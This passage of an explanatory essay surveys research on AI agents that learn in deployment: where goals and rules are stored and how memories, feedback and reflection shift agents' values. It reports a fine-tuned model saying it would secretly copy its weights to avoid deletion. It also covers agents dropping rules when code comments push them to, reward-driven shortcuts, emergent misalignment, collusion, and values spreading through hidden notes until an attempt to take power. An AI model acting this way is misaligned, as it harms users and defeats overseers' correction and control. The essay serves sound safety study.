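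Few of these tests include systems that change their weights. Asawa and colleagues tested none, though they invite others to submit such systems. The July study tested several, but only on small models. Neither benchmark can settle the dispute between Byrnes and the defenders of notes without a comparison on a leading model with equal data and computing power. There is also little evidence of how much a person would have learned from the same experience. Snorkel AI was still collecting human results for some of its tasks in November. Epoch AI has human results for its game, but it measured people against their own first two playthroughs, which may make their learning look larger than the models'.

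## Where the goals and rules that steer an agent are stored

An agent in a real job would record not only facts but also whose requests come first, what counts as finished and when to ask permission. These notes go into the same files as the facts and reach the model in the same way. When a system learns in use, part of what steers it is therefore stored outside the weights that its developer trained and tested.

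### Weights as an interpreter

One set of weights can serve as a bookkeeper's assistant or a French tutor, depending on the text in the context window. This is similar to how an interpreter works, which is a program that reads other programs and carries out their instructions. The Python interpreter is the same whether it runs a game or payroll software, and a programmer changes what the computer does by giving it a different file.

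*Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023) compares the model to a computer's processor, the context window to its working memory, and a searchable store of notes to its disk. In *Virtual Machinations*, Meijer calls language models neural computers that their users can program. On this view, the programs include notes, skill files, and the system prompt, which is the text that a developer or business places at the start of every session.

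The comparison helps in tracing faults. If a payroll comes out wrong, the programmer checks the payroll program before suspecting Python. Likewise, an agent may behave badly because of a bad note in its memory, even if its weights are sound.

Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, instead compares the weights to software and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts them in training, to the programmer. Unlike the interpreter comparison, this accounts for the habits and something like values that a model has even without instructions. Python does nothing with an empty file, but a model without instructions still answers politely, refuses some requests and takes words in their usual sense.

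### Text influences a model without binding it

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as literal interpreters. Each model received short programs in a simplified form of C and formal rules for what every symbol does, and had to give the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swapped familiar meanings, so that + meant subtract and − meant add. In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian script stood for the usual operations.

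| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

An ordinary interpreter would score 100% throughout. Most of these models could apply new rules to new symbols but had more trouble when the rules contradicted what they had learned in training. Swapping meanings barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro on these human-written programs, but on convoluted machine-generated ones it lowered the model's score from 69% to 39%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the same difficulty arises when a system prompt gives an everyday word a special meaning, because the model has also learned the ordinary one.

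Unlike programming languages, language models have no fixed rules for which of two conflicting instructions takes effect. Developers train models to follow the system prompt over the user's message when the two conflict, but this works only to a degree. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 13.2% of such conflicts. Adjusting the model's internal activations raised this to 53.0%. Code in the scaffold, such as a hook in Claude Code, can block an action regardless of what the model writes.

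Text and weights are less distinct than the comparison with software suggests. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) builds on a finding that a prompt's influence on a transformer is mathematically equivalent to an implicit change in its weights. A note and a weight update could therefore shift a model's behavior in the same direction. They would still differ in how long the effect lasts and how easily a person can find and remove its source.

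### Six places to look

The base weights, which every instance of a release shares, hold an agent's general dispositions, such as honesty or a reluctance to cause harm, and its understanding of what words mean. They also hold its skills, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that nothing keeps skills and dispositions separate. An update meant to teach an agent invoice layouts could also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

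An operator can detach an added module, such as a LoRA adapter or a Cartridge, but this removes any learned conduct stored in it along with the skills.

The system prompt usually states the agent's duties and limits. The scaffold determines what input the model receives and which of its actions take effect. If an engineer changes the scaffold to load the ten most recent notes instead of the ten most relevant, the agent may behave differently even though the notes themselves have not changed.

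Private memory belongs to one agent or user, while shared memory lets one instance's conclusions steer all the others. Several Claude Code agents working from the same CLAUDE.md file are an early example of shared memory.

| Place | Who writes it | When it changes | Can people read it? | Can they undo a change? | How easy is it to copy? | Was it there during testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
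| Base weights | The developer, through training | At each release, or in use if training continues | Barely | By restoring an old version, but not one lesson at a time | Hard, because the files are huge | Yes, as they were at release |
| Added modules | A training program, often from one user's data | At each update | Barely | By removing the whole module | Easy, but it needs the matching base model | Only if it existed before release |
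| System prompt | The developer or the business using the model | When either edits it | Yes, if they have access | Yes, line by line | Very easy | The developer's part, usually |
| Scaffold | Engineers, and sometimes the agent | With software updates, or during work | Yes, if they can program | Yes, by restoring old code | Easy | Often only in another version |
| Private memory | The agent, and sometimes its user | During or after any session | Yes, if it is text | Yes, but later notes may repeat the error | Very easy if it is text | No |
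| Shared memory | Many instances | At any time | Yes, if it is text, but there may be too much | Yes, but other instances may have copied or used it | It spreads by design | No |

Undoing a change affects only what the agent does next. For example, deleting a bad note does not reverse a payment the agent already made because of it.

### Two agents and the word "customer"

In this constructed example, a company runs an online marketplace for second-hand tools and uses two agents to settle disputes. Both run on the same frozen model and have a system prompt with the instruction to protect customers' interests. For three months, agent A has handled complaints from buyers, while agent B has helped sellers with fees.

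A buyer wants $90 back for a drill that arrived broken. The seller says it worked when it was posted, and the photographs could support either account. Given the same case, Agent A refunds the buyer and Agent B releases the money to the seller.

Each agent has followed the instruction using the definition of "customer" in its own notes. In Agent A's notes, customers are the people who buy tools, while in Agent B's, the customer is the seller. Agent B originally wrote, "In questions about fees, the customer is the seller," but it condensed its notes every week, and one summary dropped the first four words. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this kind of change semantic drift and attributes it mainly to repeated summaries that lose information.

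To find the cause, the company can swap the two agents' notes and rerun the case several times, since a model's replies vary. Suppose agent B refunds the buyer in 1 of 20 runs with its own notes and in 18 of 20 with agent A's. The notes then account for the difference. Next, the company removes lines from agent B's notes one at a time. Without the line about the seller, refunds rise to 12 in 20. They don't reach 18 because agent B has since written other notes that rely on its definition, such as one to release payments within a day unless the buyer has proof.

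The company never said who its customers were, so it has to decide that now. It could add a sentence to both system prompts saying that buyers and sellers are both customers and that the agents should decide disputes on the evidence. It would also have to review past decisions and correct both sets of notes, since nobody approved agent A's definition either. Retraining the base model would be a poor repair because it would affect every agent that uses the model and leave the bad notes in place. Wiping agent B's memory would remove the error, but also three months of useful knowledge about fees.

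If agent B had learned its definition through a private LoRA addition, swapping the additions would still show where the fault was, but the company would have no sentence to correct. It could detach the whole addition, or train it further and hope that only the definition changed. If the agents had shared one memory, both might have favoured the seller, with no disagreement between them to alert anyone. A test before release, with empty notes, would have found no difference between the agents in any of these cases.

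Memories can change how real agents act even when they matter much less to the task than a definition of "customer". In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with memories of a user's private life. In one case the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between quick and thorough validation before merging a company's product catalogue. They measured the share of critical settings that moved towards a worse value than the agent chose without memories. That share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories, depending on the model, and 38% to 83% with memories of someone impatient, thrifty or relaxed about risk.

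Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these are worst cases. Part of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" appearing both in a memory and as a setting. When they gave each task memories written for a different task, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. The drift persisted when commercial and open-source memory systems stored the memories. These systems often dropped the personal context and kept a general directive, much as agent B did with its note about fees.

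### Legible and bounded updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the same series as Subramani and colleagues' definition, describes two properties, each a matter of degree, that make lasting changes safer. A legible update is one that people or monitoring programs can read and understand, such as a sentence in a file. A bounded update can move the system only a limited distance from the version its developer tested.

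An update can be bounded or legible without being both. A small LoRA addition with a strict limit on drift is bounded but hard to read. Notes that accumulate without limit are legible line by line, but the agent that uses them may end up behaving very differently from the one that was tested. If an update is neither bounded nor legible, the developer cannot see what has changed or rely on the old tests.

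Legibility is only useful if someone reads the text. If 1,000 agents each did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens of notes per task, they would produce 10 million tokens, or about 25,000 pages, a day. A program would have to do most of the reading. Reviewers also can't foresee every effect of a note by reading it. They would probably approve a memory recording that a user skims novels, without guessing that it could affect a product catalogue.

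What a bound allows depends on how the developer measures distance. The drift formula given earlier averages ln(p_new / p_old) over the tokens the new model writes. Suppose an update changes the probabilities for only one token in every 10,000 that agent B writes, the one that rejects or approves a refund. If the probability of rejection there rises from 1% to 99%, that token contributes about 4.5, and the average drift is only 0.00045. A harmless change of style that made every token the agent wrote 5% more likely would give an average drift of 0.049, about a hundred times as much. A limit on average drift could allow the dangerous change and block the harmless one, so a developer would also need to measure changes in the decisions that matter.

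Harmful content is easier to remove from text than from weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from weights to brain surgery that nobody can yet perform reliably. But text is also much easier to copy. At 100 megabits a second, a 25-kilobyte file of notes takes two thousandths of a second to send, while a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours. The notes may also work with another company's model, as the exchange of lessons between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 showed.

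*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that if files define an agent's personality and goals, the agent could copy them and start new agents with the same character, without stealing any weights. The post still favours learning through text, on the grounds that unreadable memory shared by many instances is a greater danger.

### When training and context conflict

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested written rules that went against a model's trained values. They gave coding agents a rule in an instruction file, AGENTS.md, followed by 12 programming requests in a row. One rule required the agents to export user records without removing personal details. In some runs, the code contained comments urging the agents to break the rule, such as a warning that auditors had objected to the exports.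 Other runs reversed this, with a rule requiring privacy and comments in favour of useful data.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned the rule against privacy when the comments objected to it, but almost never abandoned the rule favoring privacy. In a similar test of speed against security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule favoring speed in every run by step 9. The asymmetry suggests that trained values made some comments more persuasive than others, since agents that simply obeyed whatever they read last would have followed the comments equally often whichever rule they had. By contrast, Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal details despite a rule against it. The projects were small and each rule forced a choice between two options, so these rates may not hold in ordinary work.

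Context can also override safety training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies how harmful examples in a prompt can lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, with no change to its weights. It cites Afonin and others, who explain this as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow its context. Telling the model to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

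Stored memories can influence a model even when they contain no instructions. In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), details about a user shifted models' reasoning about open-ended questions by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model. Further training of small and medium-sized models reduced this influence but did not remove it.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, looked for a rule that predicts which side prevails. They gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, a goal that it could protect only by doing something harmful. They had already used the model's own comparisons to rank the goals by importance and the harms by severity. A simple sum then accounted for more than half of the variation in its choices on cases held back from the fitting:

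d = a + b × importance − c × severity

Here a, b and c are fitted numbers, and d is the log odds of choosing harm. When d is 0, the model is equally likely to choose harm or refuse. In an invented example where d is −2, the probability of harm is about 12%, and a more important goal that adds 2 to d raises it to 50%. If a much worse harm puts d at −6, the same addition raises the probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Under this formula, a sufficiently important goal can outweigh any harm. But the formula describes one model and leaves much of the variation unexplained.

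Jaipersaud and Creager also found that the model did harm less often when it had to discover the conflict by searching a simulated mailbox, but mostly because it never got as far as a decision. The low rate of harmful actions in this setting is therefore little evidence that the model would refuse.

### Where values should sit

One position is that developers should put values deep in the weights, so that later text and training cannot easily displace them. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models characters such as sarcastic or caring, then told them to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models whose character came from a system prompt often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants, while models with a trained character were more likely to keep it. However, the experiment measured how the models sounded more than what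 they did. A request to stop role-playing also seems especially likely to override a character assigned by a prompt.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems behaving well to the data for pretraining, the early stage when a model learns from a huge body of general text. These documents made up about 1% of the text. After identical later training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model chose the misaligned option in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a model trained without the documents. The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

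In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the pretraining documents. To test whether the values survived further learning, they trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model's values weakened, but those of models that had seen the reflections from the start remained stronger than the others'. The reflections did not protect refusals in the same way. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Replaying 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

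The findings of these two studies conflict on how early developers have to begin. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added only at the end of pretraining did not change which values the model put first. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added late. Their models chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time when the documents appeared only in the last 1% of training, and 13.2% when they appeared throughout. The studies used different material and tests, and their largest models had 3 billion and 6.9 billion weights, so results for a frontier model could differ from both.

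Another proposal is to put values in explicit text at the top of an agent's list of goals and train the model to follow whatever that list contains. People could then read the values, argue about them and change them without retraining. But anyone who can edit the text can also remove the values, and a model's context usually includes text from strangers. The models in the experiments above also did not follow written rules reliably. Even if a model obeyed perfectly, its disposition to obey would have to be in the weights, so the proposal still relies on training for the most important value.

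The first two positions can be combined. In the marketplace, a reluctance to deceive buyers belongs in the weights, because no list of rules will cover every opportunity for deception. The definition of "customer" belongs in text, because the company sets it and may change it. A limit on refunds can go in the scaffold, which will enforce it regardless of what the model does.

Both the core model and its accumulated memory affect how an agent behaves, so an evaluator needs to test the model alone and also with the memory and tools it will use. Some people argue that no one can judge a core model's values apart from its experience and surroundings, just as no one can judge a person's values without considering their education or community. Agents A and B partly support this view, since knowing everything about their weights would not reveal which of them would refund the buyer. But the core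 model also matters. Saebo and colleagues gave their three models the same files, and the comments that led GPT-5 mini to protect personal details had no such effect on Grok Code Fast 1. Testing a model with its memory is much harder than testing it alone, because even 20 notes that may or may not be loaded give more than a million possible combinations.

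## How learning in service can change an agent's goals

Agent B came to treat sellers as its customers because a summary of its notes accidentally left out four words. A different summary might have shifted its goals in the opposite direction. Other changes have a more predictable direction. A new belief can alter what an old goal requires, and feedback can reward conduct that the developer would not have chosen. An agent that reflects on conflicting values may merge them into one, and a shared memory can spread one instance's values to the others.

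It can be hard to tell whether an agent's goal has changed. Suppose an agent starts to give the welfare of AI systems as much weight as human welfare. It may have a new value, or it may value moral persons as it always did and now count AI systems among them. Juggins (2026), in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, leaves the question open and measures behavior. Most other experiments also measure what agents do, and their results fit either explanation.

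### New beliefs and an unchanged goal

Herd argues that learning can change an agent's alignment because agents, like people, apply their values to the world as they understand it. Most new knowledge only helps an agent do its job better, but some changes what the agent treats as important. A child who finds out that meat comes from killed animals may become a vegetarian. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it saved that conclusion, it would apply the same values very differently from then on.

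A simplified decision rule separates the belief from the goal. Let P be the set of beings the agent counts as people, and let u(i, a) be how good action a is for person i. The agent picks the action with the largest total

Σ u(i, a)

where the sum runs over everyone in P. Suppose that deleting an old AI service would benefit each of four employees by 1 and harm the service by 10. If P contains only the employees, deletion scores 4 and keeping the service scores 0, so the agent deletes it. If P also contains the service, deletion scores −6 and the agent keeps it. The rule and the values of u are the same in both cases.

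Herd wants to prevent agents from learning beliefs of this kind but expects that to be difficult. An agent that can save "reports go in this folder" can also save "LLM agents are a type of person", so a developer cannot easily block one kind of learning without blocking the other.

Juggins tested a belief close to Herd's example on Qwen3-32B, an open model. The invented fact was that in 2027 a Machine Cognition Consortium had assessed fourteen advanced AI systems with lasting memory and found that eleven were moral persons. Juggins generated 6,903 documents, from news articles to patent claims, that treated this finding as real, and fine-tuned the model on them. For comparison, Juggins gave another copy, with its original weights, a summary of the finding in its context.

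Juggins then asked the models 50 questions about an AI that had taken bitcoin from its user and defended this as payment for degrading work. The original model almost never sided with the AI. The fine-tuned model sided with it in 38% of its answers. The copy with the summary in its context sided with it much more often than that, so in this test the summary changed the model's judgements more than fine-tuning did.

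Petri, an auditing program, next put the fine-tuned model through seven longer scenarios, with five conversations each. In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the Consortium's finding did not cover it. In one conversation it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, but it also called disabling a shutdown illegitimate. It behaved much like the original model in five workplace scenarios, including one where it could have blackmailed an executive who was about to shut it down and another where it had to delete a long-running AI's memory. The remaining scenario was hard to interpret because the model kept inventing the results of tool calls.

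The new belief seemed to affect the fine-tuned model's replies only after a cue. When a user wanted to delete an annoying language model, the fine-tuned model raised little objection. Once the user mentioned that the other model was a "long-horizon agent", a phrase from the training documents, its replies began to consider whether deletion was like ending a life.

These results are the best available reply to Herd because they show that a model can state a belief firmly and still not act on it in most situations. But Juggins ran few conversations on one fairly small model and did not audit the copy that had the summary in its context. A more capable agent might work out more of what a belief implies.

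Dabas and colleagues found that less dramatic beliefs, such as memories of a user's private tastes, can have practical effects. In Llama-3.3-70B, these memories shifted activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction, such as one to be thrifty. They also scanned 6,062 real tools that agents can use and flagged 608 whose settings looked vulnerable. When they tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, they produced the effect in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one of these tests, memories of a user who was relaxed about risk led an agent to make public a private code project covered by health privacy law.

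### Harm from a growing store of ordinary memories

Accumulating memories can also make an agent behave worse, even if no single memory is harmful. Measuring this effect requires a control. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering the months before the company collapsed. The assistant committed more violations over time, such as leaking confidential information, but so did a copy without memory, because the messages themselves were becoming more sensitive.

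Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each saved version on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if a copy without memory answered safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the saved memory. In two simulated office jobs, memory systems that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a system that favoured recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%. Most of the increase in violations remained when they shuffled the order of the interactions, so the main cause was the accumulated content.

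In one example, the assistant had processed two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a second employee £25,000. Its memory condensed these into a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

The rates are high partly because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had caused trouble for at least one memory system in a pilot. On randomly chosen requests, the violation rate was lower at every store size but still rose as the store grew.

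They found a similar pattern in agents that work on a user's computer and keep notes in ordinary files. In each of 20 tasks, the agent could expose a password or similar secret by following a note it had written earlier. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes raised the violation rate in all seven combinations of model and platform. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% on one platform but reached 30% on the other. None of the agents flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra notes drew attention away from safety instructions and made talk of passwords seem routine. If so, these agents became less safe without acquiring a new goal.

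### Feedback that rewards shortcuts

A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct before release, but once an agent is in service, its rewards depend on the job. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to another round of training whose only objective is doing well at work. The same thing happens to people. Those who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulation. The post cites an early example from Wang and colleagues, in which a simulated student rewarded an agent for doing homework without obvious signs of AI writing.

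Rewards can change an agent's goals through text memory alone. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent stored what it had done and how customers rated it. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the previous ten rounds, it had refunded a customer who had no good case for a refund, and the customer had rated it highly. It then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Since a single incident caused the change, another simulated history might have gone differently.

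For a broader test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 work histories from sales, service, medicine and finance and gave them to seven leading models. In 71.8% of cases on average, the models harmed the user or the business by repeating an action that had previously succeeded. Without the histories, they never took the harmful action. In one medical case, an agent that had earned good feedback by reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The histories were designed to make such shortcuts look successful, so the figure does not indicate how often agents would learn them in real jobs.

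Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how a sensible lesson from easy work can spoil an agent's handling of hard work. Their agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A right answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If p_tool and p_alone are the chances of a right answer with and without the tool, using it pays on an easy problem when

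1.2 × (p_tool − p_alone) > 0.5

which means that the tool has to raise the chance of success by about 42 percentage points. On a hard problem, 10 points is enough. An agent should therefore learn to skip the tool on easy problems and keep using it on hard ones.

Han and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one on pairs of good and bad responses and the other by reinforcement learning. They gave the agents up to five rounds of easy problems, keeping a record of choices and rewards in the context, and then tested them on hard ones.

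| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on response pairs | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Both trained versions started ahead of the original Qwen model and finished slightly behind it. The weights did not change during the five rounds, so the record of easy successes alone outweighed the training. Reluctance to use a tool is a habit more than a value. The record contained only easy problems, so the agents had no reason to keep the tool for hard ones.

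Feedback that concerns only the quality of ordinary work can also weaken safety. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the largest Qwen3 coding model, write lessons over three rounds of fixing software bugs, then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests with no lessons in its context, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases with lessons, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Telling it to treat memories as references instead of rules raised refusals only to 66.9%. The comparison was with an empty memory, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the particular lessons and how much from having any long text about coding in the context.

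### Feedback that changes the weights

The tricks that Cursor's Composer learned from its rewards were narrow. A greater concern is that training on one kind of work will change how a model behaves in other kinds of work.

Shao and colleagues tested models that had written their own coding problems and trained on them. All of the models became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the refund agent's sudden change. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. The *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that even fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training.

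Much of this looks like catastrophic forgetting, since the model is trained on coding and never on refusing. This would also explain why replaying old safety examples worked so well for Minder and colleagues. But when Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model brief safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

Betley and others produced broad misconduct in models by training them on insecure code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is harder to explain as forgetting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

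Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think the training strengthens a bad character the model could already play. Others think the model picks up an intention implied by the examples, or that something in the training process is responsible. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the result, and the usual scores do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

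*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. The Llama result shows that smaller models can be affected too, at least with different data and a different scoring method. In most cases the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the performance gain. But larger models were affected more severely.

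Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage from the narrow training as broad but uneven. They used a model's activations on each question before the training to partly predict how well it would answer that question afterward. The effect therefore depends on the original model as well as on the new data.

In these experiments, researchers deliberately chose bad training data. A deployed agent would learn from mixed data, most of it unobjectionable. Emergent misalignment would be a risk if the agent's job consistently rewarded one kind of misconduct, such as hiding a tool's faults from buyers, and the operator trained the agent's weights on the results. It is much less likely when the work is honest and someone checks the training data.

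### Reflection that outlasts the session

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent may come to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo compares this to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians are the clearest human example. They start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare and explain their other intuitions in terms of it.

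In Ngo's account, two pressures oppose each other. Simplicity favours a single principle that settles every case, and conservatism favours keeping the values the agent already has. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent prefers the set of values with the lowest

complexity + k × departures

where departures are the past judgements that the new values would reverse, and k is the weight of conservatism. Three separate values with a complexity of 3 each reverse nothing and cost 9. One broad principle with a complexity of 3 reverses four judgements and costs 3 + 4k. The agent adopts the principle if k is below 1.5 and otherwise keeps its three values.

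The resulting goals may be good or bad. An AI that values both obedience and human morality might come to aim for what people would want under ideal conditions. One that values emotional connection and appearing trustworthy might come to seek influence over people. Ngo suspects that an unfamiliar situation could trigger such a change, as when a politician thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. Tests before release could then miss the change.

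Memory lets an agent build on its earlier conclusions. Suppose the marketplace's agent has notes telling it to answer quickly, keep ratings high and avoid passing small disputes to staff. When these instructions conflict, it may conclude that they all serve one aim, preventing complaints. If it saves that conclusion, it may later infer that it should make the complaint form harder to find.

Whether agents will question their goals is disputed. An agent can think hard about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing, and developers may train agents not to ask. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that agents have to question their intermediate goals in order to plan well, and that this habit could extend to larger goals. Agents may also question their goals when human preferences are unclear or when instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless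 conflict, as they sometimes do. Some developers also invite reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its values and find that it endorses them.

Ngo offers several reasons to doubt that agents would go far in this direction. People feel a strong urge to make their morality consistent but rarely their taste in food, and AI systems may feel that urge less often. They may also be more conservative than people, because large networks have less need to limit complexity. Values can also narrow. If money were the only resource in training, a model that valued acquiring resources might come to value only money. An agent could also settle each conflict by adding an exception, as courts do, and never look for a general principle.

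The evidence for this route is weak. Herd mentions chat sessions in which ChatGPT, possibly aided by its memory feature, took on a persona called Nova that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. Herd also mentions long conversations between language models that reportedly ended in radical statements, but calls these signals noisy and had not tried to reproduce them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that measured values became more tightly clustered from one generation of GPT, Qwen and Llama models to the next. But that change came from developers training new models and did not involve an agent reflecting in service. Herd proposed testing reflection directly by giving simple agents a memory in text-based worlds and recording how their beliefs and values changed.

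### Values that spread through shared memory

A value that only one instance holds may matter little, but shared memory can spread it to others. In 2025 Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values are more likely to spread than others. An instance that cares about its long-term influence has a reason to make later instances share its values, unlike one that only wants to finish its current task. Mallen adds that many of the values that lead an instance to seek lasting influence are dangerous.

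In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Most instances that notice the problem do something minor about it. Occasionally, one leaves later instances a prominent note that people cannot read. Those instances become more concerned and write more notes. The concern could eventually grow strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power from the developer.

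A simple model shows when a rare value would spread. Let x be the share of instances that hold the value in one round of work, s the share that arrive at it independently, and R the average number of instances in the next round that each holder wins over. While x is small,

x_next = s + R × x

If one instance in a thousand arrives at the value independently and R is 0.5, the share of instances with the value never rises above 0.2%. If R is 1.5, the share grows from 0.1% to about 11% in nine rounds. In effect, Mallen argues that R is higher for influence-seeking values because instances that hold them try to raise it.

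Some anecdotes describe language models spreading personas through their users. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", in which chatbots encouraged users to call up the same persona in other chats, share prompts that produce it and post descriptions of it online. These anecdotes are weak evidence about the models' values. Users may have spread the personas because they found them fascinating, and observers are more likely to notice a persona that spread than the many that did not.

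Han and colleagues provide a controlled result on strategies. Eight agents played a game in which each decided whether to collude, and all of them could see what the others had done in earlier rounds. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%. The others kept what they had. If q is the chance that collusion succeeds, colluding pays on average when

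1.2 × q + 0.8 × (1 − q) > 1

which means when q is above one half. When collusion needed four agents, reinforcement learning against it initially reduced the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. The rate then rose again as agents saw that collusion worked. When success needed six or eight agents, early failures discouraged it. The shared record of results changed the agents' conduct while their weights stayed the same. But an agent that cared only about its capital would have acted in the same way throughout, so the strategy may have spread without any change in values.

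Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025 because there were no clear examples. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) showed in controlled tests that a misaligned agent's saved notes can carry its goal into later sessions, including sessions that use another model, which supports the claim that such values can persist. We don't yet know how often an agent would develop such values without a researcher's help, or whether values that seek influence would outcompete others in a mixed population. Helpful values can spread too, since an instance that cares whether future instances are honest also has a reason to leave them notes.

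Outsiders can also have a lasting influence if they get material into an agent's memory. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that such material can affect later sessions, though the studies it cites do not establish how common this is in deployed systems.

### Memory that keeps good values in place

Memory can also preserve good conduct. If the marketplace tells agent B that buyers are customers too, saving that correction can prevent the mistake in every later dispute. An agent that promises a seller an answer by Friday can keep the promise only if something records it. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that persistence would let AI systems make commitments and deals with people, which could help with alignment.

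The post describes further benefits. An agent that remembers what it did last month can explain its decisions better, provided it is honest. If a system's weights can change in service, its developer can also respond to a new kind of mistake by training the system, and the effect may last longer than that of another line in the system prompt. However, according to the post, a method that works well for teaching agents skills may work less well for teaching them values.

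Researchers studying memory and safety have mostly looked for harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' main measure counts cases in which an agent was unsafe with memory and safe without it. It leaves out the reverse cases, in which a remembered rule or correction prevented a violation, so it cannot show a benefit. Memory still seems to have made the agents they tested less safe overall, because a separate comparison on ordinary streams of messages found more violations with memory than without.

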